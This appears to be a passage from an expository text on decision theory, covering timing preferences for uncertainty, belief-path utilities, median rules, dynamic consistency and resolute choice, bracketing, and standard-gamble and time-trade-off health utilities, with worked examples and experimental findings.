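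Andries, Eisenbach and Schmalz (2014), in *Horizon-Dependent Risk Aversion and the Timing and Pricing of Uncertainty*, report that the investor in one calibration of the long-run risk model would pay even more for early resolution, 85% of her wealth. They bring the premium close to zero by assuming that people fear distant risks less than near ones. Resolving everything next month turns distant risks into near ones, which makes early resolution less attractive. But a person with these preferences may plan to take a risk and then refuse it when the time comes, so the modeller has to say which of the person's preferences to use.

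Laboratory measurements suggest that most people's premia are small. In *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) asked 61 people in Berlin to make choices about two future sessions, one and five weeks away. Participants would divide 90 minutes of each session between watching YouTube and doing a deliberately tedious task, moving sliders on a screen. A coin toss would decide whether they worked for 5 or 85 minutes of the later session. They could toss the coin immediately or just before that session, and the experimenters varied how much work each option required in the earlier session. People who accepted more work in the earlier session so they could toss the coin immediately gave up YouTube time to learn the result early. YouTube time is consumption and, unlike money, can't be saved or borrowed.

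The average premium was 4.5% of total YouTube time and the median was zero. About 59% of participants had a premium below 2%, while about 15% had one above 10%, including two who gave up more than a third of their viewing. Nobody strongly preferred to toss late. Many participants didn't care when the toss happened, though the exact share depends on the analysis. Kubler and colleagues, describing the version published in 2022, put it at roughly 40%.

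These figures concern five weeks of uncertainty about an afternoon's viewing, not a lifetime's consumption, so they don't directly refute a premium of 31%. A second result is stronger evidence against the method economists used to derive that premium. Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each person's attitudes to risk and to shifting consumption over time, then used the recursive formula to predict that person's timing premium. The predictions did not correlate significantly with the premia people showed. To find out whether Nadia cares when she hears from the hotel, a modeller will probably have to ask her, because her other choices are a poor guide.

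### Three boxes

A person may also care how the news arrives. The experiment in Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, tested this with 125 students at the University of Maryland. Each student chose one of three boxes on a screen and won $10 if it contained a prize. The student then chose how to find out. There were four problems, in random order:

- In G1, one box held a prize. The computer opened the boxes one at a time, a minute apart, and the student could have her own box opened first or last.
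- G2 was the same, except that two boxes held a prize.
- In O1, one box held a prize. The computer opened all three together, either at once or after two minutes.
- O2 was the same as O1 with two prizes.

After each choice, students said whether they would switch to the other way of finding out for each of several payments from 1 to 50 cents. The computer then picked one problem and one payment at random and carried out the student's answer. Everyone waited two minutes regardless, so nobody could leave sooner by choosing to find out early.

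Ordinary expected utility implies that a student should switch for a cent, since her chance of winning is the same either way. Depending on the problem, only 16% to 25% of the students would do so, and about a third wouldn't switch even for 50 cents. The table covers those who wanted more than a cent, excluding three students who gave inconsistent answers about the payments.

| Problem | Prizes | How the boxes open | Students with a strict preference | Chose early |
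|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | One at a time | 102 | 39.22% |
| G2 | 2 | One at a time | 95 | 58.95% |
| O1 | 1 | All together | 93 | 65.59% |
| O2 | 2 | All together | 92 | 65.22% |

Most of these students wanted to know early in every problem except G1. In G1, someone who leaves her own box until last starts with a 1/3 chance of winning. If the first box opened contains the prize, she has lost, and if it is empty, her chance rises to 1/2. Bad news is therefore final, while good news comes gradually. The reverse is true in G2, where her chance starts at 2/3. If the first box is empty, she has certainly won, and if it contains a prize, her chance falls to 1/2.

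Kreps and Porteus's theory can't explain different answers to these two problems. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0. In G1, opening her own box first is worth 1/3. If she leaves it until last, she has a 2/3 chance of reaching an even chance, which is worth (2/3)φ(½). She should therefore choose early when

1/3 > (2/3)φ(½)

which means that φ(½) is less than ½. In G2, opening her own box first is worth 2/3. Leaving it until last is worth 1/3 for the case where she learns that she has won, plus (2/3)φ(½) for the other. She should choose early when

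2/3 > 1/3 + (2/3)φ(½)

which again means that φ(½) is less than ½. Whatever the shape of φ, anyone who prefers early in one problem must prefer it in the other.

The percentages in the table come from slightly different groups of students, so each student's own answers are better evidence. About 21% of students chose late in G1 and early in G2, and only about 6% did the reverse. If students had been careless or nearly indifferent, these two groups would have been about the same size. Among the 88 students with a strict preference in all four problems, the difference between G1 and G2 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). Still, about two thirds of all the students gave the same answer to both problems, as Kreps and Porteus's theory requires. The experiment therefore refutes the theory as an account of everyone, but the theory could still be true of most of the students.

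Other theories of people's taste for information also fail. According to David Dillenberger's theory, people like uncertainty to resolve all at once, so they should never prefer late in G1 or G2, and they should be indifferent in O1 and O2. Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica proposed that people enjoy suspense and surprise, which depend on how much their beliefs move. But beliefs move by the same amounts in G1 and G2, only in opposite directions, so this theory predicts the same answer to both. To explain why some students answered G1 and G2 differently, a theory has to distinguish hope from fear.

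### Utilities for belief paths

The theory that Gul and colleagues prefer takes a belief path as its outcome. A belief path is the sequence of probabilities a person holds, from first hearing of a prospect to learning the result. In G1, opening her own box first gives a student a 1/3 chance of the path (1/3, 1, 1) and a 2/3 chance of (1/3, 0, 0). Opening it last gives her three equally likely paths:

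- (1/3, 1/2, 1), where her hopes rise and she wins
- (1/3, 1/2, 0), where her hopes rise and she loses
- (1/3, 0, 0), where she learns straight away that she has lost

In peak-trough utility, the value of a path depends on its average moment and also on its best and worst moments, much as the peak-end rule says of remembered pain. With three dates and beliefs b₁, b₂ and b₃, the formula is

w = (1 − h − l) × [g(b₁) + g(b₂) + g(b₃)]/3 + h × g(highest belief) + l × g(lowest belief)

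where g is an increasing function that governs the general taste for early or late news, h is the extra weight on the peak and l the extra weight on the trough. The weights can be negative. Someone with a negative h, for example, hates getting her hopes up.

In G1, a person who leaves her own box until last has peaks of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on the three paths, compared with 1, 1/3 and 1/3 if it opens first. The troughs are the same either way. In G2, leaving it until last lowers the troughs and doesn't change the peaks. So if she puts extra weight on peaks, she has a reason to wait in G1 that she lacks in G2. The next table uses g(b) = b^1.1, h = 0.3 and l = 0, values chosen to show that one person can give the majority's answer to all four problems.

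| Problem | Value of early | Value of late | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.385 | 0.397 | Late |
| G2 | 0.725 | 0.719 | Early |
| O1 | 0.385 | 0.377 | Early |
| O2 | 0.725 | 0.718 | Early |

Each figure is the average of w over the possible belief paths, weighted by their probabilities, so the theory is an expected utility theory. In G1, for example, the three paths for late are worth about 0.712, 0.319 and 0.159, which average 0.397. The student satisfies expected utility over belief paths, though not over prizes. Different weights describe other students. Among those who weren't indifferent in every problem, about 22% always preferred early news, 13% always preferred late news, and 29% were what Gul and colleagues call thrill seekers, who strictly preferred late news in G1 but never when all the boxes opened together.

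*Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2016) derives utilities for belief paths from axioms. The axioms include completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, applied to lotteries over belief paths. The lotteries must also be coherent, which means that at every date the person's current belief equals the average of the beliefs she may hold later. Nobody can offer the path (1/3, 1, 1) for certain, since a person who knew that her chance of winning would rise to 1 would already believe that she had won. She therefore never has to rank such an offer. Mixing two coherent lotteries always gives another coherent one, so independence doesn't require her to rank incoherent lotteries either.

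That solves a problem left over from the roulette example. Nadia's path can record her probability of keeping her $20 before and after the spin. If she stays away, her path is (1, 1). If she bets, it is (36/37, 1) when she keeps the money and (36/37, 0) when she loses it. Giving these three paths utilities of 0, 1 and −19 reproduces her choice. The thrill requires a path that starts below 1, and coherence guarantees that starting there carries a real chance of losing. The mother's preference can take the same form if the paths record her daughter's chance of getting the treat. With a fair toss the path is (½, 1) or (½, 0), and without one it is (1, 1) or (0, 0). The mother gives both fair-toss paths a higher utility than either path without a toss.

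Belief paths also leave out what a person expects to learn. Suppose a patient has a genetic test for cancer risk on 1 October and will get the result on the afternoon of the 15th. The test is informative only for people with a certain blood enzyme, and he can be checked for the enzyme on the 8th or on the morning of the 15th. He learns from the check only whether the result will be informative, so either way his belief about his health doesn't change until the afternoon of the 15th. A utility function over belief paths must therefore make him indifferent to the date of the check, while Kreps and Porteus's theory allows him to care about the date. Neither theory is a special case of the other, and a modeller has to find out whether a person wants to know only about their health or also about what they are going to learn.

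Coherence also limits what we can infer about a person's utilities from her choices. Suppose a modeller adds the person's last belief minus her first to the utility of every path, as though she enjoyed seeing her chances improve. In any coherent lottery, beliefs rise and fall by the same amount on average, so the extra term averages zero and she makes the same choices whether or not she has this preference. The peak-trough formula avoids the problem by allowing only a few ways in which a path can matter.

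How far the formula extends beyond three boxes is uncertain. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Yeşim Orhun and Collin Raymond reported in 2023 that people generally prefer information that is more decisive about good results than about bad ones. The popular choice in G1 had the opposite pattern, in which bad news was conclusive and good news came gradually. Participants in the 2023 study always started with an even chance of winning, and Gul and colleagues think this explains part of the difference. If so, a person who likes to build up hope from a one-in-three chance may want something different when she starts from one in two, and a modeller can't assume that the weights found in one problem apply to the other.

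## Ranking whole plans weighted by probability

A theory of belief paths still ranks prospects by the average utility of their paths. A more radical proposal drops the averaging. Under this proposal, a person should compare all the plans she could follow from now on and choose the one whose possible results and their probabilities, taken as a whole, she likes best.

A plan specifies in advance what to do in every situation that may arise, and a weighted plan is a plan together with the probability of each path it may lead to. Suppose the hotel will tell Nadia in June whether it is signing the contract. If it refuses, her friend will still pay $30,000 for her stake. Nadia can therefore plan to stay until June and sell only if the hotel says no. The table uses a utility of 0.35 for $30,000 and her earlier utilities for everything else.

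| Plan | Possible results | Expected utility | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $40,000 for certain | 0.60 | $40,000 |
| Stay all year | Even chance of $70,000 or $20,000 | 0.50 | $20,000 |
| Stay until June, then sell if the hotel refuses | Even chance of $70,000 or $30,000 | 0.675 | $30,000 |

Staying has a lower expected utility than selling if Nadia plans to stay all year, but a higher one if she plans to get out in June. She can't evaluate today's choice without deciding what she'll do in June, which is the main argument for ranking plans instead of single acts.

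The last column gives each plan's median result, which is the point where the probabilities, added up from the worst result to the best, reach one half. Someone who ranks plans by their medians would sell now. Plans can be scored in many other ways, and *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) put the number of published alternatives to expected utility at well over ten.

### The median rule

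A bet that pays $1 with probability 2/3 and loses $5 with probability 1/3 has a median gain of $1, so the median rule ranks it above doing nothing. Mixing both options with a 1/3 chance of losing $5 reverses the ranking. The bet then pays $1 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and loses $5 with probability 5/9, so its median is a loss of $5. Doing nothing still leaves a 2/3 chance of no change, so its median is 0. The rule therefore violates independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same thing in the same proportion.

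Ranking plans by their median also violates continuity, as the forum post *Median utility rather than mean?* points out. A gamble between winning $1 and losing $5 has a median of one or the other, so no such gamble is exactly as good as $0. This means the usual method of finding utilities from points of indifference fails. The median can still serve as a function U that ranks plans, and it requires only an ordinal ranking of the outcomes.

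Breaking independence can be expensive for someone who takes decisions one at a time. Suppose a draw from three balls settles these bets:

| | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | +$1 | +$1 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$1 | −$5 | +$1 |
| Bet C | −$5 | +$1 | +$1 |
| All three bets | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |

Each bet has a median of +$1. Someone who judges them separately accepts all three and loses $3 whichever ball comes up. Someone who compares whole plans sees that taking one bet has a median of +$1, taking two has a median of −$4, and taking all three has a median of −$3, so she takes only one.

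This protection is general, because a plan that does better than another on every ball also has the higher median. She therefore never picks a plan that is certain to leave her worse off than another she could have followed. The post calls choosing a whole plan in this way a single "ultra-choice" of policy. Her ranking of plans still breaks independence, but nobody can exploit this through a series of separate offers, because she has already decided how to answer them all.

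However, avoiding a sure loss is a low standard. The one bet she accepts loses $1 on average, and she would still accept it if ball 3 cost her $5,000. A commenter on the post imagined a policy that could lead to one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips, with one pony as the median outcome.

### Many choices at once

The median rule looks better when a plan covers many similar choices. Suppose a bet has a 40% chance of winning $3 and a 60% chance of losing $1. If you take it once, the median result is a loss of $1. If you take it twice, with independent draws, you have a 64% chance of winning at least once, and the median is a gain of $2. If you take it a hundred times, the median is a gain of $60, which is also the mean. *Median utility rather than mean?* argues that this is typical, because the gap between a median and a mean is never larger than the standard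 deviation, and the standard deviation tends to shrink relative to the mean as choices accumulate.

Rare disasters are a harder case for the median rule. Suppose going without a seat belt adds a one-in-a-million chance of death to each car trip, and a person will make 50,000 trips. Never wearing one adds up to about a 5% chance of death over all those trips, so the median result is survival either way, and the rule favors skipping the belt to save the trouble. The post's answer is to consider seat belts together with all her other precautions, such as looking before she crosses the street and keeping away from the edges of tall buildings. If she skipped them all, she would probably die early, so the best plan by the median rule includes many of them.

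But it includes only enough to bring her risk of dying just below one half. The post adds that she would be more careful if injuries counted too, but few people would endorse a rule that allows a 49% chance of an early death. This is an objection to using the median, and a person can rank whole plans in other ways. Buchak's risk-weighted rule, for example, also depends on the full distribution but gives some weight to every outcome.

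Some people seem to choose by something like a median when the stakes are small. In *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (2020), de Castro, Galvao and colleagues had each participant make 242 choices between pairs of lotteries. They compared expected utility with a quantile rule, which ranks lotteries only by the result a certain way up from the bottom, such as the median, which is 50% of the way up. The quantile rule fitted better for 30% to 50% of participants, depending on the measure (32% to 55% in the published version). For about 80% of people, the best-fitting point was between 30% and 60% of the way up. Participants also chose a rule for a computer program to follow on their behalf, and a similar share picked a quantile rule. But the study compared only two theories, and someone whose choices fit the quantile rule better may not be following either.

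### Hammond's decision trees

A plan protects a person only if she carries it out. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito describes a test Raiffa devised in 1968 that turns Allais's problem into a two-stage choice. An urn holds 11 white balls and 89 orange ones. If a person draws white, she can take either 100 million francs for certain or a 10/11 chance of 500 million. At 8.55 she announces which she would choose, at 9.00 she draws, and at 9.05, if the ball is white, she actually chooses.

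The announcement at 8.55 is Allais's first choice if an orange ball pays 100 million, and his second if an orange ball pays nothing. Someone with the usual preferences therefore plans to take the certain 100 million in the first case and to gamble in the second. But once she holds a white ball, the two cases offer her the same options. She will want to abandon her plan in the second case if she now prefers the certain 100 million, and in the first case if she prefers to gamble.

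In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility. For independence it goes roughly as follows, for someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M:

1. A coin toss comes first. On heads she chooses between L and M, and on tails she gets a third lottery, N. If the coin lands heads, she faces an ordinary choice between L and M, so she takes L.
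2. Before the toss, then, her prospects are an even chance of L or N.
3. Now suppose she has to choose before the toss, between "L on heads, N on tails" and "M on heads, N on tails". She can reach the same lotteries as before. If only consequences matter, she should end up with the same one, so she must prefer the mixture that contains L.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of mistakes that a person could have foreseen. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but then realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that a person can avoid such regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree only if her preferences are complete and transitive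 and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle.

The argument depends on how she treats the branches of the tree that she can no longer reach. Lotito shows that anyone with the usual answers to Allais's problem must break at least one of three conditions:

- Reduction: she evaluates a lottery in stages by multiplying the probabilities through.
- Dynamic consistency: she carries out the plan she judged best at the start.
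- Consequentialism, in Machina's sense: she treats the rest of the tree as a new problem and ignores what might have happened.

According to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, critics of Hammond most often give up the third.

### Risks already borne

Machina rejects the third condition because he thinks a risk can matter after it has passed. When orange pays nothing, a person who draws white has just survived an 89% chance of getting nothing. In Hammond's view, she should ignore that risk. Machina replies that it is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", much as last night's Thai dinner is gone but still affects what Nadia wants to eat tonight. So at 9.05 the person still compares a 10% chance of 500 million with an 11% chance of 100 million, and gambles as she planned.

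The reply leaves unclear how far back Nadia should look. Everyone has survived many risks, so taken literally, the reply could make her decision about the bakery depend on an illness she might have died of as a child. A modeller has to pick a starting date, and different dates can lead to different choices.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different way to stick to the plan, called resolute choice. A resolute person may well prefer the certain 100 million once she holds a white ball, but she gambles anyway because she decided at the start that this was the best plan. Lotito compares resolute choice with two other ways of choosing, using an example Hammond published in 1976. In it, a person would most like to try an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but once addicted she will prefer to continue. The table also covers the urn in which orange pays nothing, for someone who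 prefers the certain 100 million at 9.05.

| Way of choosing | The drug | The urn |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: does whatever looks best at the time | Plans to stop, but becomes an addict | Plans to gamble, but takes the 100 million |
| Sophisticated: rules out plans she expects to abandon | Never starts | Plans to take the 100 million, and does |
| Resolute: carries out the plan that was best at the start | Tries the drug, then stops | Plans to gamble, and does |

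The resolute person gets what she wanted at the outset in both cases. But people may not be able to choose this way, especially in the drug case, where the plan relies on an addict's willpower. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends each axiom of expected utility with a case of exploitation, and it also has a chapter against resolute choice. For economists who equate preference with choice, it makes no difference whether Machina or McClennen is right, because both describe someone who gambles at 9.05 and their explanations differ only in whether she wants to.

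### Thoma's dilemma

Being sophisticated can cost money. Suppose that at 8.50 somebody offers, for a small fee, to bind the person to gambling if she draws white. She pays because at 8.50 she prefers the 10% chance of 500 million, and she expects that she would otherwise take the certain 100 million. She could have had the same lottery for free by choosing to gamble at 9.05, so whichever ball she draws, she is poorer by the fee than she needed to be.

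The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld replied that the free option was never open to her, since she knew she wouldn't take it. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Johanna Thoma finds this unconvincing, but also denies that the lost fee proves independence. The answer depends on whether the person wants certain lotteries for their own sake or only wants the outcomes they may lead to.

Suppose she values lotteries for their own sake. At 9.05 she wants the certain 100 million and takes it, and it isn't clear why she should be judged by what she wanted at 8.50. But if such wants can't be criticized, then neither can someone who loves certainty so much that they prefer a sure $10 to a coin toss between $11 and $12. Hardly anyone on either side of the debate would accept that conclusion.

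If she instead cares only about outcomes, losing the fee whatever happens is clearly a mistake. But caring only about outcomes leaves her a lot of freedom in choosing between lotteries. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and can have 40 for certain or toss a coin for 100. Either choice seems reasonable. In the same way, it isn't irrational for the person with the white ball to gamble against her momentary preference for safety. If she does, she has no need to pay the fee, so she can avoid the sure loss without adopting independence.

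This defence wouldn't help the addict, who would have to act against a preference between outcomes. It also makes a modeller's work harder. If a person may reasonably choose a lottery she likes less because it belongs to a plan, her choice at 9.05 doesn't show how she ranks the two lotteries on their own, so the modeller also needs to know the plan.

### Refusing free information

Anyone who maximizes expected utility will never turn down free information that is relevant to a decision, since at worst she can ignore it. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves the converse, that anyone who violates independence will refuse such information in some situation, even though she isn't afraid of the truth.

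In the urn example, suppose an orange ball pays nothing and the person has to choose after the draw but before seeing the ball. She would gamble. Now someone offers to tell her the ball's colour first. If she accepts and hears "white", she will take the certain 100 million. Accepting therefore gives her an 11% chance of 100 million, while refusing gives her a 10% chance of 500 million. She prefers the chance of 500 million, so she asks not to be told.

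People avoid information for many other reasons, such as fear or a wish to escape responsibility. Wakker thinks these belong in the description of the decision and are no reason to give up independence. He concedes that the argument may look circular, because he can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the information changed something else. He therefore suggests reading the argument partly as a proposal about how to describe decisions.

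Wakker's result also assumes that the person can't commit to a plan. A resolute chooser can hear "white" and still gamble as she planned, so she has no reason to avoid the news. The result is therefore a serious problem for a sophisticated chooser who violates independence, but a much smaller one for a resolute chooser.

### Gaps in a person's preferences

Plans can also protect someone who can't compare some of her options. Suppose Nadia has no preference between a week in Lisbon and a week with her sister, and still has none if choosing Lisbon means losing $10. She isn't indifferent, because if she were, the $10 loss would make her prefer the week with her sister. She might therefore swap Lisbon for the week with her sister, and then swap that for Lisbon minus $10. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $10.

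In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested preventing this with a rule against choosing any option that is strictly worse than one you turned down earlier. After giving up Lisbon, Nadia may keep the week with her sister, but she may not accept Lisbon minus $10. She avoids the loss without deciding which holiday she likes better. Sami Petersen later worked out a formal version of the rule.

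The rule makes her choices depend on her past, which Hammond's argument rules out. Hammond instead gets completeness by starting from the option a person would avoid in each pair. Since she has to end up with something, any two options she might choose from count as compared. But someone who finds two holidays equally good and someone who can't compare them may both pick either one, so a modeller needs a test like the $10 one to tell them apart.

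### Plans too large to compare

If people should choose whole plans, they need to be able to find a good one. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that plans are the right things to evaluate and that there is usually no best plan to find.

The argument for ranking whole plans uses the example of a driver who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Both loads would fit at once, but they might damage the springs. Suppose delivering each load is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and the risk of damage from carrying both costs 5 on average. Taking one load is then worth 9 and taking both together is worth 14, so taking both is the best single action. But two separate trips are worth 18. Taking the gold alone is therefore the right choice only as part of a plan that also includes a separate trip for the silver.

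Once plans can combine separate goals, almost any plan can be improved on. Pollock imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering to the first office is worth 10, delivering to the second is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, which is better than only delivering to the first. Delivering to the first office and recharging is better still, at 15, but delivering to the second, recharging and doing another errand worth more than 2 is better than that. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan is better, no plan of limited scope is acceptable.

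A complete plan for the rest of one's life would end the sequence, since nothing could be added to it. But such a plan would be impossibly large. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, around a trillion times the estimated number of particles in the universe. These figures support Savage's dismissal of a single policy for life.

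People nevertheless solve some enormous planning problems easily. In one of Pollock's puzzles, a table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block, and each block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. A player has 300 chances to press and may pay $1 between presses to look at the table. A complete policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, but everyone Pollock asked quickly found the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look.

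Pollock proposes comparing what he calls master plans instead. A person's master plan combines all the plans she has adopted but not yet carried out. Nadia may already plan to visit her sister in August and to check the bakery's accounts every quarter. When she thinks of a new plan, she should ask whether adding it, with any changes it requires, would make her master plan better. She can improve her master plan this way without ever finding the best one.

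Expected utility makes this kind of piecemeal planning easier when the utilities of separate decisions add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Nadia can then evaluate each decision on its own. Medians don't add up in this way. Under the median rule, the bet with a 40% chance of winning $3 was bad when taken once but good when taken twice, so someone who follows the rule has to know how many such bets are coming before she can answer the first offer. The more a score depends on the whole distribution, the more of her future she has to foresee to use it.

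### Whether people combine their choices

Most people don't combine even two decisions on the same page. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two imaginary choices and then answer both:

- Either a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Either a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

In the first choice 84% took the certain gain, and in the second 87% took the gamble. Of all respondents, 73% made both of these choices, and only 3% made the opposite two.

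| Pair of answers | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain, gamble on the loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, certain loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular pair is $10 better in either event, so it stochastically dominates the popular one. When another 86 people saw each pair already added up, all of them chose the better one.

No ranking of whole plans that respects dominance can produce the popular answers, whether it uses expected utility, risk-weighting or anything else. People evidently judged each choice separately, avoiding risk with gains and taking risks with losses, as prospect theory describes. But the unanimous answers to the combined version suggest that they would revise their choices if shown the conflict. This is good evidence that, on reflection, people care more about total results than about the separate gains and losses.

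Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money in 2009, and about 28% of participants still chose a dominated combination. The share was higher in a survey with larger, imaginary sums. They estimated that 89% of people judge bets one at a time, which economists call narrow bracketing. They also proved that anyone who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple decisions, unless her caution about a given bet doesn't change with her wealth. This property is called constant absolute risk aversion, and Bernoulli's logarithmic function, for example, doesn't have it.

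Someone who fails to combine decisions perfectly may still take the other decisions into account. Andrew Ellis and David Freeman tested for this in a 2024 study, using tasks in which people divided money between risky investments, shared money with others, and shopped. Depending on the task, 40% to 43% of participants behaved as though they judged each decision entirely on its own (narrow bracketing), and 0% to 16% as though they combined them fully (broad bracketing). After adjusting for how many patterns of choice each theory allows, Ellis and Freeman classed 74% as narrow bracketers and 13% as broad bracketers.

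### Whether people keep to their plans

Experiments on choices made in stages bear on the dispute between Hammond and Machina. In 1998 Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave different groups of people the same pair of prospects in different forms. Some had to commit to a choice before a first draw that might eliminate them, and others chose only after surviving it. These two groups chose differently, but people who had survived the draw chose much like people who had never faced one. This suggests that many people violate dynamic consistency and that risks they have already escaped don't much affect their choices. The second finding fits poorly with Machina's account as a description of behaviour.

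Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer asked participants, before a compulsory first gamble, whether they would take a second one if they won and if they lost. Some who had planned to continue after a win stopped once they had actually won, and some who had planned to stop after a loss carried on once they had actually lost. Rawley Heimer and colleagues found similar behaviour among investors and in experiments. People were willing to start taking risks because they planned to stop after losses and continue after gains, but they then tended to do the reverse. More of them accepted the risk when they could commit to their plan.

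That last result suggests that people do evaluate plans. They accept a series of gambles because they like the distribution the plan would produce, even though they are bad at following it. A modeller who looked only at their later choices would conclude that they wanted to chase their losses. In 2009 John Hey and Gianna Lotito tried to classify how people deal with such conflicts, using both their decisions and their valuations of decision trees. Most participants were either naive (myopic), meaning they didn't foresee that they would change their minds, or resolute, meaning they managed to keep to the plan. Very few were sophisticated.

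### Choosing to randomise

A person can also plan to leave a choice to chance. In a study published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same two lotteries three times in a row, after telling them that the question would repeat. About 70% changed their answer to at least one repeated question. They seldom did so when one lottery was obviously better, so carelessness explains little of the switching. Nearly 30% were also willing, at least once, to pay a small fee for a coin toss to decide.

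Someone who satisfies independence would never pay for the toss, because she can't prefer a mixture of two lotteries to both of them. Paying makes sense for someone who ranks the whole distribution and prefers the mixture, like the mother with one treat. A buyer might also be unable to compare the lotteries, or want to avoid responsibility for a bad result, and we can't tell her reason from the purchase alone. Whatever her reason, if we had asked her once which lottery she prefers, we would have gotten a definite answer without learning that she wanted some chance of each.

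## Measuring one person's utilities and finding where the model fails

The simplest question a modeller can ask is which of two lotteries a person prefers. Several other methods use more elaborate questions. Each method assumes something about what the person ranks and the rule she uses to rank it, so two methods can produce different numbers for the same outcome.

Health economists often face this problem because they must compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. Suppose Omar is losing his sight and expects to live another 25 years. Each outcome for him is a health path, which consists of some number of years in one state of health, followed by death.

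### Four ways of asking

In a standard gamble, Omar chooses between a certain 25 years of blindness and an operation that gives him 25 years of full health with probability p and otherwise kills him immediately. He is indifferent when p is 0.894. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and 25 healthy years have a utility of 1, then 25 years of blindness have a utility of 0.894, just as Nadia's $40,000 had a utility of 0.6.

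The method works for any outcome Omar can rank, but it assumes that he gives each probability its stated weight. With the decision weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a probability of 0.894 counts as only about 0.70, so someone with those weights who gives Omar's answer really values 25 years of blindness at about 0.70. Loss aversion also raises the answer. If Omar thinks of the 25 years as already his, he will see the operation as risking a loss and will want a better chance of success before he accepts it.

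The certainty-equivalent method keeps the probability fixed and varies the sure outcome. Omar might say that an even chance of 25 healthy years or immediate death is as good to him as 6.25 healthy years for certain. If the utility of T healthy years is proportional to T raised to some power, the power is ½, because √6.25 is half of √25. The method needs an outcome that can vary in small steps, such as years or money, so it can't measure blindness directly. Distorted probabilities also affect the method. If Omar gave the even chance a weight of 0.42, as Tversky and Kahneman's estimates imply, the same square-root curve would lead him to say 4.4 years, and the modeller would wrongly infer a power of 0.4.

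A time trade-off involves no risk. Omar compares 25 years of blindness with a shorter life in full health, and is indifferent when the healthy life lasts 20 years. The usual score for blindness based on his answer is 20/25, or 0.8.

Omar's time trade-off shows only that he finds 25 years of blindness as good as 20 healthy years. To turn that into a number, the modeller needs a utility for each length of healthy life. If utility is proportional to duration, 20 healthy years are worth 20/25 = 0.8, and he should have been indifferent in the standard gamble at 0.8 instead of 0.894. Changing the utility scale cannot remove that conflict. If utility is proportional to the square root of duration, 20 healthy years are worth √20/√25 = 0.894, which matches his answer to the standard gamble.

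Health economists have usually explained gaps like this one by the curvature of utility for duration. Bleichrodt (2002) calls that explanation incomplete in *A new explanation for the difference* because it assumes that people follow expected utility theory. Probability weighting, loss aversion and scale compatibility also affect the answers. Scale compatibility is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in. Omar answers the time trade-off in years, so he may be too reluctant to give years up, which would raise his score.

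These biases can undo the reconciliation. If Omar treats a probability of 0.894 as 0.70, the utility of 20 healthy years has to be 0.70 of the utility of 25. That requires a power of about 1.6, so each further year would be worth more than the one before. In *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities* (2004), van Osch, Wakker and colleagues corrected the answers of 45 healthy people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. Correcting the time trade-off for curvature made little difference. They concluded that the uncorrected standard gamble scores, which were higher, were too high.

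Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a method in 1996 that finds the curve even when people distort probabilities. The modeller asks Omar for the number of years x that makes him indifferent between two coin tosses, one for x healthy years or 1 year, the other for 9 years or 4. He says 16. The modeller puts that answer into the next question, which compares a toss for x years or 1 with a toss for 16 years or 4, and he says 25. Let w be the weight he gives to the better result of a toss. His first answer means that

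w u(16) + (1 − w)u(1) = w u(9) + (1 − w)u(4)

and therefore

u(16) − u(9) = [(1 − w)/w] × [u(4) − u(1)]

His second answer gives u(25) − u(16) the same value, so the step from 9 to 16 years is worth as much to him as the step from 16 to 25, whatever w is. Square roots fit this pattern, since the square roots of 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 4 and 5. Someone with the same curve and a w of 0.42 would answer 19.2 and 33.2 years, whose square roots also rise in equal steps from 3.

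If the curve continues down to zero years, the modeller can now value Omar's 25 years of blindness without relying on any probability. Omar considers them as good as 20 healthy years, which are worth 0.894. The modeller can then use the standard gamble to measure how he weighs probabilities. He was indifferent at a probability of 0.894, so he apparently takes that probability at face value.

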